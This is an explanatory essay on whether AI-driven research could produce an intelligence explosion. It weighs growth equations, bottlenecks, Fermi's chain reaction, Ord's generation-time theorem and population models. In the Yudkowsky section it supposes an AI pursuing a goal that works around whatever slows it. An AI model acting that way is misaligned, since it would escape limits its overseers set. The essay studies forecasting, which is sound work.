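# Analogies for growth explosions driven by automation, and what they are worth in forecasting

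## What a growth explosion is and what an analogy can show

A growth explosion is a period in which the growth rate keeps rising because output feeds back into the process that produces growth. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical growth explosion in AI capability, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. The mathematician I. J. Good named the idea and gave it its usual form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

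Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, gave an earlier and more concrete version. He imagined that engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then one with that of the baby Newton for a little more. They would teach this last machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. In a note, he defined "explosive" as far faster than anything that had ever occurred in any science. He guessed 1978 for the date, and admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it more likely than not that it had none. An editor of the volume added in brackets that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them.

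Good's 1965 argument, up to "could design even better machines", establishes a feedback loop, in which the output of each round becomes an input to the next. His claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow also depends on the strength of the loop, which none of his premises addresses. Each machine might be only slightly better at design than its predecessor, while each improvement is harder to find than the last. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply to Good's sentence that the explosion may not follow, either because ideas become harder to find or because some scarce input holds the loop back.

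There has never been an intelligence explosion, so people who expect one and people who doubt one both have to argue from cases that resemble it in some respects. *Iron Makes Iron*, a 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, which is the historical norm, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make iron, for example, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, which as far as anyone knows has never happened, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own.

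### The growth equation

A single equation covers most of the possibilities. Let A be the level of whatever is growing, and let

rate of change of A = k × A^p

The constant k sets the pace. The power p, called the feedback exponent, sets how strongly the present level affects further growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k × A^(p−1). If p is below 1, this rate falls as A rises. If p equals 1, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the rate rises with A and growth is hyperbolic, meaning the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

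Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year, so that growth begins at 10% a year whatever the exponent. With p = 0.5, the square root of A rises by 0.05 each year, so after ten years it is 1.5 and A is 2.25. With p = 1, A is e^(0.1t), which is about 2.7 after ten years. With p = 2, 1/A falls by 0.1 each year and reaches zero after ten years, when A becomes infinite. The first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the ten years.

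| p | A after 5 years | A after 9 years | A after 10 years | Growth rate in year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 | 6.9% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 | 10% |
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 2.57 | 2.87 | 11% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 10 | infinite | 100% |

The row for p = 1.1 shows why an explosion is hard to identify from a chart. The process reaches infinity in year 100, but for the first ten years it is almost indistinguishable from ordinary exponential growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that this is a practical problem, because behaviour near the threshold is extremely sensitive to small differences and measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy.

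These formulas must stop applying before they reach infinity. Exponential growth in nature usually levels off into an S-curve, and hyperbolic growth can do the same. A hyperbola may still describe a long stretch of the growth better than an exponential does.

The exponent also depends on what A measures. When a quantity grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks linear in Elo points, the usual rating scale, but exponential in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Two cases with different exponents may therefore differ only in how A is measured.

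### When the thing that grows is research

For research, economists use a richer equation, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 because researchers who work at the same time repeat one another's work and need coordinating. At λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, doubling A with the same staff cuts its percentage growth rate by about 30%.

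With a fixed number of human researchers, the feedback exponent is 1 − β. Whenever ideas get harder to find, the exponent is below 1 and progress slows. Cunningham and colleagues report that it has been well below 1 in older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady growth has required ever more research effort. Jones explained sustained growth by arguing that better technology had supported a larger population, and with it more researchers.

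AI would supply researchers by a shorter route. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the mechanism in two parts: better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce builds still better systems. To put this into the equation, let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour one unit of computing power yields, and let C be the computing power devoted to research. If AI can do everything a researcher does, then L = C × A. Substituting gives

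progress = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C is held constant, this has the same form as the simple growth equation, with p = 1 + λ − β. Closing the loop has added λ to the exponent. p exceeds 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, that is, when the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1.

That ratio, the returns to research, has a plain meaning. If research input grows at a steady rate, the solution of Jones's equation has A rising in proportion to cumulative input raised to the power λ/β. Each doubling of cumulative research input then brings r doublings of efficiency. Keep λ at 0.6 and set β at 0.5: r is 1.2, p is 1.1, and growth accelerates. Raise β to 0.75 and r drops to 0.8, p to 0.85, and growth slows down. (These values are only for illustration; published estimates of r for AI software lie on both sides of 1. Some papers, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* among them, use the letter r for the exponent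 p.)

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates the same condition without exponents. A system with 200 units of input makes 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of them, so its inputs grow by 2 units, or 1%. If output doubles to 40 when inputs double to 400, inputs again grow by 1%. If output instead quadruples to 80, inputs grow by 2%, and when inputs reach 800 and output 320, they grow by 4%. Output is reinvested in both cases, but growth accelerates only if output more than doubles when inputs double.

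In this model, an efficiency explosion yields more labour of the existing kind but no gain in what the AI can understand or do. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But it also warns that unlimited computing power may not bring success in fields that lack a clean method for grading answers.

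### Bottlenecks, and two kinds of acceleration

Replacing L with C × A assumes that AI does all the research work. If it does only part, the remaining work limits the gain. Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, describes this limit. If a fraction f of a job becomes s times faster and the rest keeps its old speed, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times faster.

A hypothetical research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent on tasks that AI can take over and 10 on tasks that only people can do. If AI does its tasks ten times faster, they take 9 days and the whole project takes 19, which makes it 5.3 times faster. The human tasks, formerly a tenth of the time, now take more than half of it. They have become the bottleneck, the step that limits the speed of the whole process at a given time. Even if AI finished its tasks instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so it could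 never become more than ten times faster. If AI could instantly do 99 of the 100 days' work, the project would be 100 times faster, and if it could do all of the work, human tasks would no longer limit the speed. The last percentage point can therefore matter more than the first ninety-nine, which is why the dispute over whether AI can take over all of AI research or only nearly all of it is important.

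*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research using a similar division. It defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can perform, which corresponds to f. Efficiency is research output per unit of computing power on the automated tasks, and it acts roughly as s does. AI progress can raise either, but as long as there are some tasks AI can't perform, the cap limits the effect of efficiency gains.

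Amdahl's law applies strictly only where tasks follow one another and none can replace another, which economists call weak links. A laboratory can often reduce the bottleneck, for example by running many cheap simulations in place of one slow experiment. Human labour is also only one possible bottleneck, and an AI company that replaced every employee could still have to wait for its experiments to finish. The bottlenecks Cunningham and colleagues list include human labour, which stays necessary if AI agents lack research taste, data, and computing power for experiments, for training and for running the AI researchers.

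The cap also changes the growth equation. If people do a tenth of the work, unlimited AI labour can make research at most ten times faster. Once AI labour is abundant, a further rise in A adds almost nothing through L, and the feedback exponent falls from 1 + λ − β back towards 1 − β, losing the λ that closing the loop had added.

Automation can therefore produce a one-off speed-up or a self-sustaining acceleration, and the two are easy to confuse. A one-off speed-up raises k and leaves p below 1. If the process with p = 0.5 is made 5.3 times faster, it initially grows at 53% a year, and A reaches about 13 after ten years instead of 2.25. But the growth rate falls from the start and is back at 10% after about sixteen years. In a self-sustaining acceleration, p is above 1 and the growth rate keeps rising without outside help. Cunningham and colleagues include this condition in their definition,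 which requires AI to be sufficient to accelerate progress while human labour, training compute and other external inputs stay constant.

A one-off speed-up can still be enormous. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that this alone would bring many of the dangers people associate with an explosion. A rising growth rate also doesn't prove that p is above 1. As AI takes over 50%, then 90%, then 99% of the work, the maximum speed-up rises from 2 to 10 to 100 times, and progress gets faster at each stage. After full automation, progress might settle at a fast but constant rate.

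Evidence from inside AI companies already raises this difficulty. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty, and that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence behind the estimate. *Iron Makes Iron* accepts the finding as good evidence of weak recursion, but points out that AI companies had meanwhile enormously increased the computing power they use to run their models. The doubled pace could be a one-off speed-up or the start of a self-sustaining acceleration, and we cannot tell which from this figure while outside inputs are growing so quickly.

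### What an analogy can carry

An argument from analogy starts from a known case, the source, and applies it to an unknown one, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form: the source resembles the target in some known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. The conclusion never follows with certainty. How much support it gets depends on the known similarities and differences, and on whether the similarities are relevant to the further feature.

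In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid reasoned that other planets might harbour life because, like the Earth, they circle the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The similarities were real, but Reid had no good reason to think they were what made the Earth habitable. Engineers who study stresses in a planned structure by watching water in pipes have a much stronger analogy, because the same equations govern the water and the stresses, so a measurement of one can be converted into a value for the other. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, explains the difference by defining analogy as the same system of relations holding across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements themselves are alike. Cotton and software look nothing alike, but comparing them could still be useful if, in both, cheaper output made the next improvement easier to produce.

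A fruitful analogy can also mislead for years. Nineteenth-century physicists compared atoms to tuning forks and searched spectral lines for harmonic patterns. Quantum theory later explained the spectra in an entirely different way.

People use analogies for three purposes in the debate over an intelligence explosion, and each purpose requires a different standard for judging them. Some analogies only illustrate. The howl of a microphone placed too near its loudspeaker shows clearly how a loop can build on its own output, but it is not evidence about AI.

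Other analogies prove that something is possible. One real case of growth that accelerated for a long time refutes the claim that growth never does so. Sceptics can use the same method. Iron tools helped to make more iron for thousands of years without a growth explosion, which refutes the claim that any technology that helps to produce itself must cause one. A proof of possibility needs a case that actually happened, and it doesn't show how likely the outcome is. An imagined case can show what follows from a set of assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold.

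The most ambitious analogies supply a number, such as a doubling time, a speed-up or a value of r, that the forecaster carries over from source to target. This is justified only if the causes behind the number operate in the target with about the same strength, as they do for the engineers' water pipes. Near the threshold, a mismatch can reverse the forecast. A forecaster who borrows an r of 1.2 for a field whose true value is 0.8 will predict an explosion when progress is going to slow down.

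The mathematics points to four questions to put to every case:

1. Did the output feed back into the process? A machine that makes cloth faster does not thereby design the next machine. Without feedback, the case can be evidence about one-off speed-ups and their size, but not about acceleration that sustains itself.
2. What became the next bottleneck? Amdahl's law makes the unautomated remainder decisive, and in a historical case one can look up what the remainder was and how long it took people to deal with it.
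3. Did returns diminish? This concerns β, and its balance with λ. A fair answer requires a measure of output that means the same thing in the source and in the target.
4. How long was one trip around the loop? This is the generation time, and in AI it differs greatly from loop to loop: Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the training of a new leading model at about three months, and the building of a chip factory at years.

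## The nuclear chain reaction

The nuclear chain reaction is a feedback loop with a sharp threshold that physicists can calculate. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used it in 2008 to explain how an intelligence explosion might begin. He was debating the economist Robin Hanson online, and the exchange later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the fission releases a little over two new neutrons on average. Some escape the material, some hit atoms that absorb them without splitting, and the rest cause more fissions. The multiplication factor k is the average number of further fissions that one fission causes. (It is unrelated to the constant k in the growth equation.) Suppose 1,000 atoms split. If k is 0.9, the next generation has 900 fissions, the one after it 810, and the fiftieth about 5. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth has about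 117,000. If k is exactly 1, the reaction continues at a steady level, and physicists call the material critical.

A reaction below the threshold can still multiply its input a great deal. If each fission causes k more on average, one initial fission leads to 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) fissions in all, which is ten if k is 0.9 and a thousand if k is 0.999. Uranium constantly emits a few neutrons spontaneously, so the rate of fission in a pile just below the threshold settles at a high but steady level. Similarly, after a one-off speed-up, research proceeds at a faster but steady pace.

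### Fermi's pile

In October and November 1942 Enrico Fermi's group at the University of Chicago stacked graphite bricks and lumps of uranium into what they called a pile. Each new layer made it harder for neutrons to escape and so raised k. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, describes how the group watched for the threshold. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. The foil gave 42 counts a minute at layer 15, 221 at layer 29, 1,360 at layer 45 and 12,400 at layer 54.

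It is hard to tell from these counts alone at which layer they will become infinite. But Fermi knew from theory that if the material were only just good enough to be critical at infinite size, the count would grow with the square of the pile's effective radius, so he divided the squared radius by the count. At the same four layers this ratio was 390, 229, 70 and 9.5. The curve reached zero at about layer 56, and the group built 57 layers.

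On 2 December they pulled out all but one of the strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, and then withdrew the last strip in steps. After each step the neutron level rose and levelled off. In the afternoon Fermi ordered the strip out another 12 inches and, according to the Nuclear Museum, announced: "Now it will become self-sustaining." This time the level kept climbing. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006 and the level doubled roughly every minute. At about half a watt an automatic device pulled the safety rods in and stopped the reaction. (Yudkowsky gives a doubling time of two minutes. In Fermi's report two minutes is the "relaxation time", which usually means the time to grow by a factor of about 2.7.)

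With k at 1.0006, a doubling takes ln 2 / ln 1.0006, or about 1,156 generations. At one doubling a minute, a generation lasted about a twentieth of a second on average. Most neutrons were far quicker. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains that about 99.4% of neutrons are "prompt", meaning they come straight from the fission. The other 0.6% are "delayed", because they come from fragments that break down later. The delayed neutrons must have arrived around nine seconds late, on average, to stretch the mean generation to a twentieth of a second.

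Counting only prompt neutrons, the pile's k was 1.0006 × 0.994, or about 0.9946, so the reaction would have died out without the delayed neutrons. It could therefore grow only as fast as those neutrons arrived. If the group had raised k by another 0.6%, k would have been 1.0006 from prompt neutrons alone. Yudkowsky puts the doubling time in that case at a tenth of a second.

| Neutrons counted | k | Average generation | Neutron level |
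|---|---|---|---|
| All, in the pile as built | 1.0006 | about 0.05 s | doubles every minute |
| Prompt only, same pile | 0.9946 | about 0.0001 s | halves every hundredth of a second |
| Prompt only, k raised by 0.6% | 1.0006 | about 0.0001 s | doubles every tenth of a second |

The table uses the prompt generation time that Yudkowsky's figure implies. If that time were ten times longer, the level would double every second, which is still too fast for anyone moving a strip by hand. Either way, a 0.6% increase in k is enough to make the reaction too fast for people to steer.

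### Yudkowsky's argument from the pile

Yudkowsky argued in his debate with Hanson that a smooth increase in inputs can bring a change in kind. One more layer of bricks, or another foot of withdrawn cadmium, may move k from 0.9994 to 1.0006. At 0.9994 the reaction levels off, and at 1.0006 it grows until something stops it. Someone who assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56 would have been badly wrong. He suggested asking what the equivalent of k is for an AI that improves itself, meaning how many further improvements each improvement triggers on average.

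In 2013 Yudkowsky used k to sort the positions in the debate. If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Supporters of this view argue that many problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so w units of work return only log(w). If w is 1,000, the first return is about 6.9, and reinvesting it adds less than 0.01. If k is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. Supporters of this view point out that the economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades while many clever people reinvested their discoveries, and they see no reason why AI would change that pattern.

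In this analogy, an "intelligence explosion" requires k to be well above 1 from prompt neutrons alone, which here stand for improvements that feed back quickly. Yudkowsky argues that this could happen because evolution didn't need exponentially more effort to get from earlier hominids to modern humans, and because an AI could reinvest its discoveries in its own intelligence, while people have never been able to use theirs to build bigger or faster brains. An AI might rewrite its own software or obtain more computers within a short time, without waiting for new chip factories.

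The distinction between prompt and delayed neutrons is more useful here than k. AI research also has quick and slow feedback loops, and the quick ones may be too weak to sustain themselves. Forethought describes a case in which software improvements can't drive an explosion alone but might do so together with better chip technology, which takes longer to develop. AI progress would then resemble Fermi's pile, where the delayed neutrons determined how fast the reaction grew.

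The pile's behaviour also qualifies Yudkowsky's lesson about thresholds. Fermi found that the number of neutrons took a long time to level off just below the critical point and rose slowly just above it. With the strip one centimetre from the critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours. For a while, the reaction would have looked much the same on either side of the threshold. It would have grown violently only a little further above the threshold, where prompt neutrons could sustain it without delayed ones.

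### Where research differs from uranium

The most serious objection is that k barely changes while a pile runs, whereas the returns to research may fall with every round. At half a watt, Fermi's pile split about 16 billion atoms a second. Half an hour at that level would have used up less than a trillionth of its uranium-235, the kind of uranium that fissions most readily, so the last atom would have been as easy to split as the first.

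Suppose instead that the first improvement to an AI triggers 1.5 more, but that k falls by 10% each round because the easy ideas go first. The number of improvements per round rises for four rounds, to about 2.7 times the initial number, and then declines. The process dies out even though it starts much further above the threshold than Fermi's pile ever was, and measuring k at the start wouldn't reveal that it will.

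This objection rests on a difference between fission and research. A chain reaction releases energy from atoms that are already in place, and every fission repeats the last one, whereas research has to find something new each time. Yudkowsky conceded in 2008 that a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code over and over, but he thought one could still speak of an average k if improvements triggered others with enough regularity. Hanson replied that insights vary enormously in how many problems they help to solve. Probably a few apply very widely and many apply narrowly, and the narrow ones stop being useful when their problems no longer matter. He had also observed that when tools help to improve one another, the burst of improvement usually ends quickly. If insights vary as much as he thinks, an average taken over the last hundred improvements may be a poor predictor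 of the next hundred.

Yudkowsky pointed to a difference that works the other way. Uranium bricks don't push a cadmium rod back out, but an AI pursuing a goal might look for ways around whatever was slowing it down, such as an experiment that needs less computing power when computing power is scarce. That could keep k up for longer than a fixed set-up would allow, though it gives no reason to assume there is always a new idea to find. Yudkowsky noted that he did not intend the story of the pile as an argument by analogy. He meant the pile as a simple process to start from, and it works well for that purpose.

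The analogy also has a mathematical mismatch, because criticality separates decay from growth, while the disputed threshold in AI research separates growth that slows down from growth that speeds up. With a constant k just above criticality, the neutron level grows by the same percentage in each generation, which is exponential growth. Fermi's pile therefore wasn't a growth explosion under the definition used for the term, because its growth rate didn't keep rising.

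### Generation time and the singularity

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative takes a different quantity, the generation time, from the chain reaction. Researchers who study epidemics and populations also use it. In a population, it is the average age of parents when their children are born. Ord asks how the generation time affects the mathematical singularity, the date at which hyperbolic growth reaches infinity.

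In the usual equations, each gain feeds back instantly, but real loops move in steps. Ord's example is the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, and the volume rises one step with each trip. These steps are so short that a smooth curve describes the sound well enough. In AI research a step may last months or years, and a smooth curve can then give the wrong answer.

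There can be no singularity if every trip around the loop takes the same time, or if the trips get shorter but never shorter than some minimum time. Only a finite number of trips fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite however fast the gains grow.

The example with a feedback exponent of 2 and an initial growth rate of 10% a year reached infinity after ten years. Suppose the gains arrive once a year instead, each equal to a tenth of the square of the current level. After ten years the level is only about 6, but it passes 16,000 in year 15, 26 million in year 16 and 70 trillion in year 17. A fixed training time for new AI models would have a similar effect. Capability could not become infinite at a finite date, but each model could still improve on its predecessor by a larger factor than the previous model did, and growth would then be faster than exponential.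 Ord regards such growth as the default outcome of a strong loop with discrete steps. The simple growth equation cannot produce it, since any exponent above 1 leads to a singularity.

To get a singularity, the generation time has to shrink towards zero, and quickly enough. Ord's singularity theorem gives two conditions:

1. The durations of all the trips, added together without end, come to a finite total.
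2. The gains from all the trips, added together without end, exceed every limit.

The level grows past every bound within a finite time if and only if the durations of the trips have a finite total and the gains do not. If the durations add up to infinity, only finitely many trips are over by any date, so the level is still finite then, however large the gain from each trip. If the gains have a finite total, even infinitely many trips lead to a finite level. Trips lasting 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on are all over within one year. Trips lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on are never all over, because that sum grows without limit, though very slowly. When the durations do have a finite total, gains that shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are enough.

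A very small difference in how quickly the trips shorten can determine whether there is a singularity. If the nth trip takes 1/n of a year, there is none. If it takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, infinitely many trips are completed in about 101 years. The first million trips take 14.4 years on the first schedule and 13.5 on the second, and no realistic measurement of a few early trips could tell the two apart. A shrinking doubling time doesn't settle whether a singularity is coming either, because larger gains per trip can shorten it while the trips stay the same length.

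Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times in AI can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI may be able to rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but this leaves the model itself unchanged and would probably soon run out of improvements. Better methods for the main training run take months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. If AI reduces the overall generation time to some minimum, and each generation then multiplies capability by a constant factor, growth speeds up for a while, settles into a much faster exponential, and eventually flattens as capability nears a ceiling. This argument is evidence against a literal singularity, but it offers much less reassurance about safety, since the faster exponential could be as dangerous as any other large speed-up.

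Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach a compatible result from the research equation. They assume that AI labour depends on the software of a fixed time earlier, because new systems take time to deploy, while the difficulty of finding ideas depends on the current level. They prove that any such delay, however short, removes the singularity for every value of r, the returns to research. In their illustration, r is 1.386 and efficiency starts at a pace of one doubling every 4.5 months. Without a delay, it reaches infinity in under 17 months. With a three-month delay it never does, but in the long run its logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months, so a thousandfold gain becomes roughly a millionfold gain in that time. The proof doesn't cover systems in which some improvements feed back instantly.

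This result removes the mismatch between the two thresholds. The 6.4 months come from the same formula as the pile's doubling time, generation time × ln 2 / ln k, with r in place of k and the delay as the generation time. In this model the logarithm of efficiency multiplies as neutrons do. When that logarithm grows exponentially, it doubles at regular intervals, and efficiency itself grows faster than exponentially. Provided that r stays constant, it therefore plays the same mathematical role in AI research as k does in the pile.

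The analogy fits control rods less well. Any one of Fermi's cadmium strips could bring the pile below the threshold. In the version of the research model without a delay, Li and colleagues find that moving a constant share of the AI workforce to other tasks, such as safety work, only postpones the singularity. The share has to rise with capability to turn the growth into an ordinary exponential. With their illustrative values, the share is 47% at ten times today's capability and 85% at a thousand times.

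The chain reaction therefore gives forecasters good reasons to look for thresholds and to time each loop separately, but it can't give them the value of k for AI. Even Fermi didn't get his value from theory alone. His group tested samples of each uranium and graphite arrangement beforehand, and those tests put k too low by about 0.003 or 0.004, several times the 0.0006 by which the finished pile's k exceeded 1. The United States Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* says that the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. The group was safe because it kept measuring as it built and knew which ratio would fall to zero at the threshold.

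AI researchers have no such ratio. Ord shows that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about how returns behave at higher levels, though he counts such measurements as some evidence. Generation times are easier to observe, and he suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report theirs, especially for the main stages of training.

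## World population and the equation that reached infinity in 2026

World population probably went through a growth explosion, whereas Fermi's pile grew only exponentially. Population grew by about 0.05% a year at the time of Christ and by about 2% a year in the 1960s. In 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois extended this trend and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. When that day came, about 8.3 billion people were alive. Economists have since explained the acceleration by a feedback loop in which more people produce more ideas and those ideas allow the population to grow. Some writers on AI expect machines to replace people in this loop.

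### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) contrasted people with other animals. Most populations grow more slowly as they get denser, because their members compete for food and predators find them more easily. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply for a while and then level off. But people can communicate and form coalitions, so *Doomsday* treated humanity as a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition might play better, and then the population's growth rate would rise with its size.

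To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. The formula that fitted best was

population = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The formula typically missed the population estimates by about 7%. It corresponds to a feedback exponent p of about 2.01 in the growth equation, so population grew almost exactly as in the example with p = 2. The annual growth rate is roughly one divided by the number of years left until the formula reaches infinity, which gives 1% with 100 years left, 2% with 50 and 10% with 10.

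"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" calculates that Charlemagne could have predicted the 2026 date to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, and Napoleon to within 30. The paper also runs the formula backwards for fun. This gives 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

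In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer compiled population figures back to one million BC. The table compares the formula with his figures up to 1990 and with more recent estimates after that. Each growth rate is the yearly average over the following ten years.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth, formula | Growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
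| 1950 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | | |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | | |
| November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 | | |

The last actual figure comes from an article on the Polish news site Interia, *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (2026). The article also reports that the United Nations expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in 2084.

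Von Foerster and his co-authors didn't mean the date seriously. Their margin of error was five and a half years either way, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really believe in an infinite population and wanted to show that accelerating growth leads to trouble, in a way that would get attention. The paper's subtitle makes the prediction conditional on population growing as it had for two thousand years. The researchers hoped it wouldn't, and called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population at a chosen level, which in 1960 would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half.

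Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and he defended the paper in print without ever admitting to a joke. The historian Alan MacEachern, who went through von Foerster's archive for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), found that von Foerster and his coauthors had first planned to write that humanity would "choke" to death, then chose the funnier "squeezed". He also found that von Foerster mistook a joking letter to the journal *Science* for an attack, wrote a withering reply, and had to revise it at the last minute. Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to forecast with a model that never changes, and to urge people to act before the planet's limits forced a change.

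However, part of the paper was a real forecast. The paper concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations. It should be judged on its prediction that growth would keep accelerating unless people deliberately stopped it.

### People, ideas and food

Kremer's model explains why population might have followed such a curve. It has two parts.

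The first concerns ideas. Inventing a plough takes the same effort whether a thousand people or a million will use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Kremer therefore assumed that the growth rate of technology is proportional to population.

The second part is Malthus's theory that population rises until income per person falls to the level at which births and deaths balance. Better technology then leads to more people, who are no richer than before. The size of this effect depends on how quickly crowding lowers income. Kremer's generous estimate is that land accounts for one third of output, in which case population must grow eightfold to halve income per person. Doubling technology therefore supports eight times as many people.

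Together, the two parts make the growth rate of population proportional to its size. This is a feedback exponent of 2, almost exactly what von Foerster and his students had found.

The loop could accelerate growth even if β were high, with ideas rapidly getting harder to find. Kremer considers a case where each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so β is 1. The feedback exponent falls only to about 1.67, and growth still accelerates. With his assumptions about land, it would accelerate for any β below 3. In an AI loop driven by software alone, growth accelerates only if β is below λ, which is at most 1. Population growth could therefore have accelerated for thousands of years under conditions in which a software loop would slow down.

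Kremer also tested the model on societies that had no technological contact with one another. Those that started with more people had faster growth in technology and population. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on whether world population followed a particular curve.

### How the loop broke

In Kremer's simplest model, population adjusts to new technology at once. In his fuller version, population adjusts at a limited speed, so income per person starts to rise once technology improves faster than population can catch up. At first, higher incomes can raise population growth further, but at high incomes people have fewer children as they get richer. The accelerating growth therefore raised incomes enough to slow population growth, which broke the feedback loop between population and technology.

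Demographers call the move from large families to small ones the demographic transition. World population growth peaked in the 1960s at about 2% a year and then declined. People kept having ideas that raised output, but richer societies no longer turned the extra output into extra people. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Von Foerster and his students had called for a cut of about this size, and it happened without the peoplo-stat they proposed.

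The curve would have failed even if people had kept wanting large families. Under the formula, population had to double in about thirteen and a half years from 2000, and then again in less than seven. People take longer than that to grow up and have children. Human generation times can't shrink towards zero, so Ord's theorem about generation times rules out a population singularity.

If population drove technological progress, slower population growth should have stopped that progress from accelerating. World economic growth did stop accelerating in the middle of the 20th century, which *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites in favour of this family of models. Other changes in the same decades could have contributed, so the timing alone doesn't prove the connection.

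### Would AI close the loop again?

The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that it could, in an essay that credits most of its good ideas to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Before industrialisation, extra wealth paid for more food, which supported more people, some of whom became inventors. Industrial societies put much of their wealth into machines instead. A tractor can do the work of many farmhands, but it can't invent a better tractor, so adding machines didn't speed up research as adding people had.

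AI that can do research would give societies a way to turn money into researchers again. They could spend the proceeds of growth on more AI systems, whose discoveries would produce more growth. Alexander points out that the systems wouldn't have to be much smarter than people, as long as more money could always buy more of them. He describes the argument as very speculative and expects some other bottleneck to appear eventually.

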